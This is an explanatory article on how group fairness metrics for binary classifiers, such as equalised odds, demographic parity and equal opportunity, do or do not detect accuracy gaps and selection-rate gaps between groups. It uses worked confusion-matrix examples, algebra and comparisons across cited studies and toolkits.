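# Whether equalised odds and other group fairness metrics detect accuracy gaps and prediction dependence on a sensitive attribute equally well

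## The two kinds of group difference and the metrics that measure them

Group fairness metrics compare how a predictive model treats groups of people defined by a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race. Most of them apply to binary classifiers, which are models that give one of two answers, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or default. Researchers have proposed dozens of these metrics. One of the best known is equalised odds, which holds when a model has the same error rates in every group.

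A classifier can treat groups differently in two ways. An accuracy gap is a difference between groups in the share of correct predictions. Prediction dependence is a statistical association between the predictions and the sensitive attribute. When predictions are binary, dependence means that groups differ in selection rate, the share of a group that the model predicts positive, whether or not those predictions are correct. Either difference can occur without the other.

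Suppose a company has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and half of each group is qualified. Recruiters read every application from the first group carefully and hire 50 people, 45 of them qualified. They pick 50 people from the second group at random, of whom about 25 are qualified. The selection rate is 50% in both groups, so the hiring decisions are statistically independent of group. But the company made the right decision for 90 of the 100 applicants in the first group and for only about 50 in the second. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, a guide from the developers of an open-source fairness package, gives a version of this example with a careless or ill-intentioned employer. The pattern doesn't require ill will, however. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, note that it can also arise when a model has little or no training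 data for one group.

Suppose two driving examiners each see 100 learners, of whom 50 can drive safely. The strict examiner fails ten of the safe drivers and passes no unsafe ones. The lenient examiner passes all the safe drivers and ten unsafe ones. Each makes ten mistakes, so they are equally accurate, but the strict examiner passes 40 learners and the lenient one passes 60. If all the men went to the strict examiner and all the women to the lenient one, the results would depend on sex even though there would be no accuracy gap between men and women.

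Predictions can depend on a sensitive attribute even when they are all correct. An optician who is never wrong will still prescribe reading glasses to more sixty-year-olds than twenty-year-olds, because more sixty-year-olds need them. Hardt and colleagues make this point about the perfect predictor. A difference in selection rates is therefore not by itself proof of unfair treatment.

### From the confusion matrix to the metrics

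All the metrics discussed here are calculated from each group's confusion matrix, a table that counts true positives (people correctly predicted positive), false positives (people wrongly predicted positive), true negatives and false negatives. *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) gives a worked example with an orange group of 60 loan applicants and a blue group of 40, where "positive" means repaying on time. The lower half of the table below is calculated from the counts in that example.

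| | Orange group | Blue group |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 28 | 8 |
| False negatives | 12 | 12 |
| True negatives | 12 | 16 |
| False positives | 8 | 4 |
| Base rate (share who truly repay) | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Selection rate (share predicted to repay) | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| True positive rate (share of repayers predicted to repay) | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| False positive rate (share of defaulters predicted to repay) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
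| Accuracy (share of correct predictions) | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Positive predictive value (share of predicted repayers who repay) | 0.78 | 0.67 |

(The paper's running text has the two false positive rates the wrong way round. The counts settle it.)

Let Y be the true label, Ŷ the prediction and A the sensitive attribute, with A = 0 for the orange group and A = 1 for the blue group. TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and a subscript marks the group.

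- The accuracy gap is the difference in the share of correct predictions: P(Ŷ = Y | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = Y | A = 1). For the loan model it is 0.07.
- The demographic parity difference, or statistical parity difference, is the difference in selection rate: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). Here it is 0.30. The true labels play no part in it.
- The equal opportunity difference is the gap in true positive rate alone: TPR₀ − TPR₁. Here it is 0.30.
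- The equalised odds difference is the larger of the two absolute gaps in true and false positive rate: max(|TPR₀ − TPR₁|, |FPR₀ − FPR₁|). The gaps are 0.30 and 0.20, so it is 0.30.
- The average odds difference is the signed mean of those gaps: ½[(TPR₀ − TPR₁) + (FPR₀ − FPR₁)]. Here it is 0.25.
- The average absolute odds difference is the mean of their absolute values: ½[|TPR₀ − TPR₁| + |FPR₀ − FPR₁|]. It is also 0.25 here, because both gaps have the same sign.
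- Predictive parity is a condition and not a difference. It holds when a positive prediction is equally likely to be correct in every group: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1). The loan model fails it, 0.78 against 0.67.

So one model yields values between 0.07 and 0.30, depending on the metric. The model approves orange applicants at twice the rate of blue ones, but an auditor who looked only at accuracy would find a modest gap of seven percentage points.

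Equalised odds is also a condition. Hardt and colleagues, who introduced it, define it as the independence of prediction and attribute given the true label. For a binary classifier, this means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. They also propose equal opportunity, a weaker version for cases where the positive label is the desirable one. In lending, it requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group, but it places no requirement on people who would default.

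### Independence, separation and sufficiency

A common scheme sorts these conditions into three families. Aameri and Allin (2020), in *Intro to Fairness + Bias in Classification*, lecture slides that credit a course by Moritz Hardt, state each family as a claim of statistical independence:

- Independence: Ŷ is independent of A. Demographic parity is this condition, and the demographic parity difference measures departures from it.
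- Separation: Ŷ is independent of A among people with the same true label Y. This is equalised odds. Equal opportunity is the half of it that concerns truly positive people.
- Sufficiency: Y is independent of A among people with the same prediction Ŷ. Predictive parity is the half that concerns positive predictions. The other half is that negative predictions are equally reliable across groups.

Garg and colleagues show how the three fit together. Within a group, the joint distribution of label and prediction factors in two ways:

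P(Y, Ŷ | A) = P(Y | Ŷ, A) × P(Ŷ | A) = P(Ŷ | Y, A) × P(Y | A)

Sufficiency requires P(Y | Ŷ, A) to be the same for every group. Independence requires the same of P(Ŷ | A), and separation requires it of P(Ŷ | Y, A). The remaining factor, P(Y | A), is the base rate, a property of the people in the data that the model does not affect.

Prediction dependence is the failure of independence, one of the three families, but an accuracy gap does not correspond to any of them. If C is 1 when Ŷ = Y and 0 otherwise, equal accuracy means that C is independent of A, and none of the three families is defined in terms of C. Accuracy is the sum of two cells of the joint distribution of Y and Ŷ, the true positives and the true negatives, so two groups can have equal accuracy even when all four cells differ between them.

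The driving examiners have equal accuracy, at 90%, yet all three conditions fail: the selection rates are 0.40 and 0.60, the true positive rates 0.80 and 1.00, and the positive predictive values 1.00 and 0.83. Conversely, the company with the hat satisfies independence but has an accuracy gap of 40 points.

A model can satisfy equalised odds and still be more accurate for one group than another. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3 in both groups, which satisfies equalised odds. If 80% of one group and 20% of the other are truly positive, the model is right about 86% of the first group and 74% of the second. Prominent descriptions of equalised odds get this wrong. Hardt and colleagues write that it "enforces that the accuracy is equally high in all demographics", and the Fairlearn guide repeats the claim almost word for word.

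Neither equalised odds nor demographic parity implies the other, but the same guide also presents equalised odds as the stricter condition, as if any model that met it would also meet demographic parity. The infallible optician makes no errors in either age group, so equalised odds holds, yet the selection rates still differ.

### One abbreviation, several formulas

In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) blamed the field's rapid growth for its "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation". Some of the inconsistency is harmless, such as calling equalised odds "error rate balance", or demographic parity "group fairness" or "independence". The term "disparate impact" is slightly worse, because some writers use it as a synonym for demographic parity, while others reserve it for the ratio of the two groups' selection rates.

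The abbreviation EOD causes confusion because papers use it for both the equalised odds difference and the equal opportunity difference, and only the first includes false positives. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) introduced AIF360, a widely used open-source toolkit that has a function for each, both with the initials EOD. Readers can be sure which metric a paper reports only by checking the formula.

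The term "equalised odds" does not specify a single number, because it involves two gaps that can be combined in different ways. Fairlearn returns the larger gap by default and their mean as an option. The R package yardstick, in *R/fair-equalized_odds.R*, takes the largest group difference in sensitivity or specificity, which is equivalent to Fairlearn's default because specificity is one minus the false positive rate. AIF360 has separate functions for the larger absolute gap, the signed mean and the mean of absolute gaps, and another part of the toolkit calls the mean of absolute gaps "average odds error". Holistic AI's *holisticai.bias.metrics.average_odds_diff* computes the signed mean, and its documentation gives −0.1 to 0.1 as the acceptable range.

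Two other formulas are in use. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) writes equalised odds as the signed sum of the gaps, which is twice the average odds difference. Fairo's *Equal Odds Difference* adds the gap in true positive rate to the gap in true negative rate. This is twice the gap in balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, so it measures something different from the other formulas. For the same loan model, "equalised odds" is therefore 0.30 by Fairlearn's default, 0.25 by its mean option, 0.50 by the survey's formula and 0.10 by Fairo's.

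The average odds difference is a signed mean of the gaps in true and false positive rates, so opposite gaps can cancel. AIF360's developers nonetheless write that a value of 0 "indicates equality of odds". In April 2024, a user objected on AIF360's public issue tracker that the toolkit wrongly presents the metric as a relaxation of equalised odds. The objection is correct, as the company with the hat shows. Its true positive rates are 0.9 and 0.5 and its false positive rates are 0.1 and 0.5, so the average odds difference is zero even though both rates differ between the groups.

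A contributor to Fairlearn proposed a function named average_odds_difference, which could have added to the confusion because AIF360 has a different function with the same name. A maintainer noticed the conflict while reviewing the code change, *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio to support "average odds"*. AIF360's function lets positive and negative differences cancel, whereas the proposed one averaged their absolute values. The developers turned the proposal into an option on Fairlearn's existing function.

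*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) goes further and rates both equalised odds and the average odds difference as inadvisable for clinical models, despite their wide use. The reviewers object that there is no settled way to combine the two rates, and that the word "odds" is misleading because in statistics it means the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence. They would accept, with caution, the separate gaps in true and false positive rate if both are reported together. These ratings are the reviewers' judgement, not an experimental result, but the loan model's four different values support the objection about combining the rates.

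### Which metrics published studies use

Fields differ a good deal in which metrics they report. The survey by Hort and colleagues covers methods for reducing bias in classifiers on tabular data, with searches up to July 2022, so its counts describe past practice. Among 324 publications with experiments, they counted 109 distinct fairness metrics. The demographic parity difference was the most common (136 publications), followed by equal opportunity (91), the ratio of selection rates (60), equalised odds (51) and the false positive rate difference (38). Only 29 publications, about 9%, reported the difference in accuracy.

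Clinical research, by contrast, more often uses performance-based metrics, which compare some measure of model performance between groups, than parity-based metrics, which compare positive predictions. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) found 435 papers that assessed group fairness. Of these, 346 (79.5%) used performance-based metrics, 134 (30.8%) used parity-based metrics, and 63 (14.5%) used both. By subtraction, 283 papers (65%) used a performance-based metric and no parity-based one. Studies of images and video relied mostly on performance-based metrics.

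Liu and colleagues count equalised odds and equal opportunity as performance-based, along with plain differences in accuracy, so the four in five clinical papers in that category did not necessarily all look for accuracy gaps. Matos and colleagues similarly class 48 of the 63 metrics in their review as "performance-dependent", meaning that they require true labels. Sorting metrics this way is sensible, since labels can carry biases of their own, but it does not separate them by the kind of group difference they measure. Accuracy and equalised odds both require true labels, yet the examiners have equal accuracy and an equalised odds difference of 0.20. How much a paper in the performance-based category could have shown about prediction dependence therefore depends on which metric it used.

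The choice of metric matters most when a publication uses only one, as 45% of those in Hort and colleagues' survey did. The company that drew names from a hat would get a perfect score if judged only by the demographic parity difference, and so would the two examiners if judged only by the accuracy gap.

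## What each metric measures when the groups have equal base rates

The equalised odds difference is 0.40 for the company with the hat, the same as its accuracy gap, and 0.20 for the driving examiners, the same as the gap in their selection rates.

The numbers match because half of each group is truly positive in both examples. Whenever that is the case, the equalised odds difference equals the size of the accuracy gap plus the size of the selection-rate gap. A few lines of elementary algebra prove this and also show what the other metrics measure.

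### Rewriting the metrics

Let T be the gap in true positive rate, TPR₀ − TPR₁, and let F be the gap in false positive rate, FPR₀ − FPR₁. Take half their difference and half their sum:

u = ½(T − F)

v = ½(T + F)

The average odds difference is v by definition, and u is the gap in balanced accuracy. Since the true negative rate is 1 − FPR, a group's balanced accuracy is ½(TPR + 1 − FPR). Subtracting one group's value from the other's leaves ½(T − F). Sudhakar, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) give the same derivation in *Mitigating Bias in Visual Transformers via Targeted Alignment* for a fairness metric they call the Balanced Accuracy Difference. *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification* (2021) also uses this metric, alongside equal opportunity and equalised odds.

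Adding u and v gives back T, and subtracting u from v gives back F. Any metric built from T and F is therefore also a function of u and v:

- The equal opportunity difference is T, which is u + v.
- The equalised odds difference is the larger of |T| and |F|, that is, of |u + v| and |v − u|. If u and v have the same sign, |u + v| is the larger and equals |u| + |v|. If they have opposite signs, |v − u| is the larger and again equals |u| + |v|. So the equalised odds difference is always |u| + |v|.
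- The average absolute odds difference is the mean of |T| and |F|. One of these is |u| + |v| and the other is the difference between |u| and |v|, so their mean is the larger of |u| and |v|.

These formulas contain no base rates, so they hold for any binary classifier and any two groups. In the loan model, T is 0.30 and F is 0.20, so u is 0.05 and v is 0.25. The sum of u and v is the equalised odds difference, 0.30.

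### What the two terms mean at a base rate of one half

Base rates matter for the interpretation of u and v. Suppose a share p of each group is truly positive. The correct predictions are the true positives and the true negatives, so a group's accuracy is p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR). The positive predictions are the true positives and the false positives, so its selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. Subtracting one group from the other gives:

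accuracy gap = pT − (1 − p)F

selection-rate gap = pT + (1 − p)F

*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) proves a more general form of the second equation, with an extra term that is zero when the groups have the same base rate.

At p = ½ the accuracy gap becomes ½(T − F), which is u, and the selection-rate gap becomes ½(T + F), which is v. The formulas for the metrics then read:

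- equalised odds difference = |accuracy gap| + |selection-rate gap|
- average absolute odds difference = the larger of |accuracy gap| and |selection-rate gap|
- average odds difference = selection-rate gap
- equal opportunity difference = accuracy gap + selection-rate gap

The average odds difference and the demographic parity difference are therefore equal at this base rate, although only the average odds difference requires true labels.

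If base rates are equal and a classifier satisfies equalised odds (T and F are both zero), the accuracy gap and the selection-rate gap are also zero, whatever the common value of p. The statement by Hardt and colleagues that equalised odds enforces equal accuracy is therefore correct here, though it is wrong in general. In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) prove that equalised odds implies demographic parity when base rates are equal. The reverse does not hold, since the company with the hat satisfies demographic parity but not equalised odds.

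### Three models with the same equalised odds difference

Suppose a bank has 200 applicants from each of two groups, and 100 in each group would repay a loan. The bank might use one of three models.

Model 1 approves 90 repayers and 10 defaulters from group 0, and 70 repayers and 30 defaulters from group 1. Its predictions do not depend on the sensitive attribute, because it approves 100 people from each group. There is still an accuracy gap, because it makes 20 mistakes in group 0 and 60 in group 1.

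Model 2 approves 90 repayers and 30 defaulters from group 0, and 70 repayers and 10 defaulters from group 1. It makes 40 mistakes in each group, so there is no accuracy gap, but its predictions depend on the group because it approves 120 people from group 0 and only 80 from group 1.

Model 3 approves 80 repayers from each group, along with 10 defaulters from group 0 and 30 from group 1. It is less accurate for group 1 and approves more people from that group.

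| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (group 0, group 1) | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| False positive rate | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.3 |
| Accuracy | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.85, 0.75 |
| Selection rate | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.45, 0.55 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.75, 0.88 | 0.89, 0.73 |
| Accuracy gap | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Demographic parity difference | 0 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
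| Equalised odds difference | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average absolute odds difference | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Average odds difference | 0 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Gap in positive predictive value | 0.20 | −0.13 | 0.16 |

The equalised odds difference is 0.20 for all three models. It detects a 20-point accuracy gap and a 20-point selection-rate gap equally well, so an auditor who knows only this value cannot tell whether a model has an accuracy gap, a selection-rate gap or, like Model 3, some of each.

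Models 1 and 2 differ only in that the groups' false positive rates are swapped. The equalised odds difference ignores the sign of each gap, so it is the same for both models. But the signs distinguish the two kinds of group difference. In Model 1, one group has the higher true positive rate and the lower false positive rate, so the model is more accurate for that group. In Model 2, the same group has the higher rate on both measures, so the model is more likely to approve its members.

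The bank would need to fix the two models differently. For Model 1, it needs better information about group 1 or more training data from that group. Model 2 sorts both groups equally well but approves group 0 more readily, and correcting that difference might be enough.

The demographic parity difference is zero for Model 1, as it was for the company with the hat. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) lists this among the metric's shortcomings. Charpentier writes in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) that demographic parity "has nothing to do with the quality of the predictive model".

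An auditor can separate the two kinds of difference using metrics that AIF360 already computes. The equalised odds difference is |u| + |v| and the average odds difference is v, so subtracting the absolute value of the second from the first leaves |u|. The result is 0.20 − 0 = 0.20 for Model 1 and 0.20 − 0.20 = 0 for Model 2. The average absolute odds difference does not distinguish the two models, because it is 0.20 for both.

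### Cancellation in the average odds difference

Model 1 has an average odds difference of zero because its gaps in true and false positive rate, 0.2 and −0.2, cancel out. *FairBalance* (Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) correctly states that a value of zero means only that the sum of the true and false positive rates is the same in both groups. The paper also says that the metric shows whether a model favours one group over the other. This is a fair description when the base rate is one half, because the metric then equals the selection-rate gap. The metric therefore does not measure whether the model is equally accurate for both groups.

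The cancellation can hide an accuracy gap of any size. Rivas and Frank construct a family of examples to prove a related point, that equal selection rates are compatible with any gap in true positive rate from −1 to 1. Both groups have a base rate of one half. One group has a true positive rate of t and a false positive rate of zero, and the other has a true positive rate of zero and a false positive rate of t, so the selection rate is t/2 in both. The average odds difference is zero for every value of t, while the accuracy gap is t. At t = 1 the model is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other, yet its average odds difference is still zero, the middle of the range that Holistic AI's documentation gives as acceptable.

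The same algebra applies to FairBalance, Yu and colleagues' own method. FairBalance reweights the training data so that positive and negative examples count equally within every group, which in effect gives every group a base rate of one half. It guarantees an average odds difference of zero in the training data, with predicted probabilities in place of yes-or-no predictions. At a base rate of one half, this guarantee constrains selection rates but does not limit the accuracy gap. Yu and colleagues also report the equal opportunity difference, which equals u + v, and point out that equalised odds holds exactly when both metrics are zero. If v is zero, the equal opportunity difference equals u, which is the accuracy gap.

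Sudhakar and colleagues' results show how much the choice of metric can change the disparity reported for a trained model. They trained an image classifier to recognise smiling in photographs of celebrities and compared faces with and without high cheekbones. The true positive rates were 92.83% and 67.76%, a gap of 25.07 points, and the false positive rates were 9.65% and 2.94%, a gap of 6.71 points. They report an average odds difference of 15.89, which they call "Equalized Odds", and a Balanced Accuracy Difference of 9.18. The two add up to 25.07, as the identity requires. In a second task, predicting wavy hair for men and women, the two metrics were 19.76 and 12.10, which add up to 31.86, again the gap in true positive rate.

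Sudhakar and colleagues mainly compare methods for reducing bias, and adding their two reported metrics gives each method's equalised odds difference. On the smiling task, domain independent training has the best "Equalized Odds" of the five methods, at 13.12. But its Balanced Accuracy Difference is 8.59, so its equalised odds difference is 21.71, the worst of the five. TADeT, the method they propose, scores 14.77 and 2.42, which add up to 17.19, the best of the five. On the other two tasks, domain independent training has both the best "Equalized Odds" and the best equalised odds difference.

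Sudhakar and colleagues describe a model whose gap in true positive rate rises slightly after an intervention while its gap in false positive rate falls a lot. The average of the two gaps falls, so the model appears fairer, even though people who are truly positive now face a larger difference in treatment between groups. They propose also reporting the Balanced Accuracy Difference, which works because u and v together determine both gaps. Reporting the two gaps separately would convey the same information and be easier to interpret.

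### The blind spot of equal opportunity

The equal opportunity difference is 0.20 for both Model 1 and Model 2, so it detects either kind of difference when the other is absent. It is zero for Model 3, which approves the same share of repayers in both groups but three times as many defaulters from group 1. Model 3's accuracy is 10 points higher for group 0 and its selection rate is 10 points higher for group 1, but the metric misses both gaps because they cancel.

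Equal opportunity can also miss these gaps when the base rate is not one half. If T is zero, the accuracy gap is −(1 − p)F and the selection-rate gap is (1 − p)F. Equal opportunity therefore misses every case in which one group's selection rate is higher and its accuracy is lower by the same amount. These gaps can be very large when positives are rare. Suppose 10% of each group is truly positive, and a model classifies everyone in group 0 correctly but predicts that everyone in group 1 is positive. Its accuracy is 100% in group 0 and 10% in group 1, but the equal opportunity difference is zero because the model finds all the truly positive people in both groups.

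Hardt and colleagues deliberately designed equal opportunity to leave out people whose true outcome is negative. Whether this is acceptable depends on what a positive prediction does to people. If a bank approves a loan by mistake, the applicant may seem to benefit, at least at first. But if a positive prediction triggers a fraud investigation, equal opportunity leaves out innocent people, including those wrongly investigated.

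The equal opportunity difference also depends on which outcome the analyst labels positive. If the analyst codes default as positive instead of repayment, the metric compares the share of defaulters the model rejects in each group. For Model 3 these shares are 90% and 70%, so the metric goes from 0 to 0.20 although no decision has changed. The equalised odds difference is 0.20 under either coding because it includes the gaps among both repayers and defaulters.

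Rivas and Frank derive the opposite case, in which the groups have the same base rate and the same false positive rate. The selection-rate gap and the accuracy gap then both equal p times the equal opportunity difference, because F is zero in both equations. With p = ½, a 20-point equal opportunity difference would mean a 10-point accuracy gap and a 10-point selection-rate gap in the same direction. The equal opportunity difference is also 20 points for Models 1 and 2, so it is no better than the equalised odds difference at identifying which kind of gap a model has.

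### What predictive parity does

Predictive parity is not a function of u and v. *FACT* (2020) formulates demographic parity and equalised odds as linear equations in the cells of the two groups' confusion matrices, so sums and differences are enough to relate them. Positive predictive value, however, divides the true positives by all the positive predictions, and the model determines their number. *Maximal Fairness* (2023) describes positive predictive value as a vertical ratio in the confusion matrix, in contrast to the horizontal ratios behind equalised odds.

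*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova with an identity that ties positive predictive value to the error rates and the base rate for any classifier. With PPV for positive predictive value, it can take this form:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = [p / (1 − p)] × [TPR / FPR]

If the groups have the same base rate p, predictive parity holds exactly when the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate is the same in both groups. Equalised odds is stricter because it requires each of the two rates to match.

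In Model 1 the ratios are 9 and 2.3, so predictive parity fails, with positive predictive values of 0.90 and 0.70. It must fail whenever a model has an accuracy gap and equal selection rates, because a smaller share of the positive predictions is then correct in one group. The gap in positive predictive value equals the accuracy gap divided by twice the selection rate, so for a given accuracy gap it grows as positive predictions become rarer.

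In Model 2 the ratios are 3 and 7, and predictive parity fails in the other direction, with values of 0.75 for group 0 and 0.88 for group 1. The bank approves fewer people from group 1, and those it approves are more likely to repay. Its rejections are more reliable in group 0, where 88% of the people it rejects would have defaulted, against 75% in group 1. Overall accuracy is the same in both groups.

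Predictive parity therefore fails in both models, but the size of the gap in positive predictive value does not reliably indicate the size of the underlying difference. The examiners and Model 2 both have equal accuracy across groups and a 20-point gap in selection rates, yet the gap in positive predictive value is 17 points for the examiners and 13 for Model 2.

A model can also satisfy predictive parity while its accuracy and selection rate both differ between groups. Suppose half of each group is truly positive, and the true and false positive rates are 0.9 and 0.3 in group 0 and 0.6 and 0.2 in group 1. The true positive rate is three times the false positive rate in both groups, so 75% of positive predictions are correct in each. But accuracy is 80% in group 0 and 70% in group 1, and the selection rates are 60% and 40%. The equalised odds difference is 0.30, the sum of the accuracy gap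 (0.10) and the selection rate gap (0.20).

When the base rates match, equal opportunity and predictive parity together detect any violation of equalised odds, though either can miss one alone. If both hold, the true positive rates are equal and so are the ratios of true to false positive rate, so the false positive rates must also be equal. Garg and colleagues show that this depends on equal base rates. If the base rates differ, equal opportunity and predictive parity can both hold only if the false positive rates differ.

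### Other common base rates

Many conditions that models predict are much rarer than one in two. If the groups still share a base rate p, adding and subtracting the equations for the accuracy gap and the selection-rate gap gives:

T = (selection-rate gap + accuracy gap) / 2p

F = (selection-rate gap − accuracy gap) / 2(1 − p)

Suppose a model has an accuracy gap of d and no selection-rate gap. Then |T| is d/2p and |F| is d/2(1 − p). If it instead has a selection-rate gap of d and no accuracy gap, |T| and |F| have the same values as before, and only the sign of F changes. In both cases the equalised odds difference is

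d / (2 × min(p, 1 − p))

where min(p, 1 − p) is the smaller of the two shares. So the metric is equally sensitive to an isolated gap of either kind at every common base rate, and it cannot distinguish between them at any.

This symmetry is visible on a graph that plots each group as a point, with its false positive rate on the horizontal axis and its true positive rate on the vertical axis, as in an ROC plot. The equalised odds difference is the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances between the two points. Bargh and colleagues show that points with the same selection rate lie on a straight line with a slope of −(1 − p)/p. Charpentier shows that points with the same accuracy lie on a line with a slope of (1 − p)/p. An isolated accuracy gap therefore puts the two groups on the same falling line, and an isolated selection-rate gap puts them on the same rising line. Because the slopes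 differ only in sign, gaps of the same size produce mirror-image arrangements with the same horizontal and vertical distances.

The lines get steeper as positives become rarer, so more of the difference appears in the true positive rate. The next table gives the results for an isolated gap of 2 percentage points.

| Base rate in both groups | Equalised odds difference, either kind of gap | Average odds difference, accuracy gap only | Average odds difference, selection-rate gap only |
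|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 2% | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

The result in the last row is easy to produce. Suppose 1,000 patients in each group take a screening test, and 20 in each group have the disease. The test finds 18 of the 20 in group 0 but only 8 in group 1, and it raises 40 false alarms in group 0 and 50 in group 1. It therefore flags 58 people in each group, and its accuracy is 95.8% in group 0 and 93.8% in group 1. The accuracy gap is only 2 percentage points, even though the test misses 2 sick patients in group 0 and 12 in group 1. The equalised odds difference of 0.50 reflects this disparity much better.

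If the groups swap their numbers of false alarms, the test is 94.8% accurate in both, and it flags 68 people in group 0 and 48 in group 1. A 2-point gap in selection rate has replaced the accuracy gap, and the equalised odds difference is still 0.50. The size of the gap at a given equalised odds difference depends on the base rate. At 0.50, the gap is 2 points here and would be 50 points if half the patients were sick.

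The average odds difference is zero for an isolated accuracy gap only when the base rate is one half. At other base rates, T and F differ in size and cancel only partly. At a base rate of 2%, the average odds difference is almost the same for the two kinds of gap. Balanced accuracy also fails to separate them. In the second version of the screening test, the two groups have identical accuracy, but their balanced accuracy differs by 24 points because it gives the 20 sick patients as much weight as the 980 healthy ones.

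A low equalised odds difference still guarantees small gaps in accuracy and selection rate at any common base rate. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, prove an upper limit on the accuracy gap, which is twice the equalised odds difference when base rates are equal. They note that a tighter limit may exist, and with equal base rates the equalised odds difference itself is a tighter limit. The accuracy gap is pT − (1 − p)F, and p and 1 − p add up to one, so its size can't exceed the larger of |T| and |F|, which is the equalised odds difference. The same argument applies to the selection-rate gap, so if the metric is 0.03, neither gap is larger than 3 percentage points.

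## What changes when base rates differ

That guarantee holds only if the groups have the same base rate. When base rates differ, a model can satisfy equalised odds and still have an accuracy gap or a selection-rate gap, as in the earlier examples. A short calculation gives the size of both gaps.

### What remains when equalised odds holds

Suppose a model has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in both groups. Let p₀ and p₁ be the groups' base rates, and let TNR be the true negative rate. The earlier formulas for selection rate and accuracy still apply, with each group's own base rate in place of p. Subtracting one group from the other gives:

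selection-rate gap = (p₀ − p₁) × (TPR − FPR)

accuracy gap = (p₀ − p₁) × (TPR − TNR)

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) derives a general version of the selection-rate equation. Zhao and colleagues derive the accuracy equation in terms of errors, with FPR − FNR in place of TPR − TNR. The two differences are equal, because the false negative rate (FNR) is one minus the true positive rate.

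Suppose 60% of the applicants in group 0 and 20% of those in group 1 would repay a loan. A bank's model has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3 in both groups. It approves 66% of group 0 and 42% of group 1, a gap of 24 points (0.4 × 0.6). It classifies 82% of group 0 and 74% of group 1 correctly, a gap of 8 points (0.4 × 0.2). The equalised odds difference, the equal opportunity difference and both versions of the average odds difference are all zero.

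Equalised odds therefore misses both kinds of group difference here, but it misses more of the prediction dependence. This is typical of useful models. TPR − FPR measures how well a model separates positive cases from negative ones, so it grows as the model improves. TPR − TNR compares the model's accuracy on positive cases with its accuracy on negative ones, and it can be zero however good or bad the model is. If the bank's model had true positive and true negative rates of 0.95, the selection-rate gap would be 36 points and the accuracy gap would be zero. In general, if a model satisfies equalised odds and is right about more than half of the cases in each class, its selection-rate gap is larger than its accuracy gap.

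### Perfect models and one-class models

The next table compares five models at the same base rates, 0.6 and 0.2. Each pair of values lists group 0 first.

| Model | True positive rate | False positive rate | Selection rate | Accuracy | Equalised odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's model | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.66, 0.42 | 0.82, 0.74 | 0 |
| Perfect model | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.60, 0.20 | 1, 1 | 0 |
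| Rejects everyone | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.40, 0.80 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 |
| Approves the best 40% of each group | 0.67, 1 | 0, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.33 |

A perfect model has no accuracy gap, but its selection-rate gap equals the base-rate gap. Zhao and colleagues prove that this is the largest selection-rate gap a model satisfying equalised odds can have.

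A model that rejects everyone has the opposite profile. Its selection rate is zero in both groups, so its demographic parity difference is zero and it satisfies equalised odds. But it is right only about people who would default, so its accuracy is about 80% in group 1 and only 40% in group 0. This accuracy gap equals the base-rate gap.

The last row shows a failure in the other direction. The model approves 40% of each group and picks repayers first. In group 0, everyone it approves would repay, but it rejects a third of the repayers. In group 1, it approves all the repayers, and the rest of its approvals go to defaulters. The groups have the same accuracy and selection rate, but the equalised odds difference is 0.33. This can't happen when base rates are equal, because the metric is then zero whenever the accuracy and selection rate gaps are both zero.

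One-class models do occur in practice. Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information*, trained a baseline model to recognise bangs (a fringe) in photographs of faces. It predicted "not bangs" for all 6,880 evaluation photographs. The equal opportunity difference was zero, and the researchers also count the gap in positive predictive value as zero, although that value is undefined when a model makes no positive predictions. Accuracy was 85.9% for men and 75.1% for women. This gap of 10.73 points equals the gap in base rates, since 14.1% of the men and 24.9% of the women had bangs.

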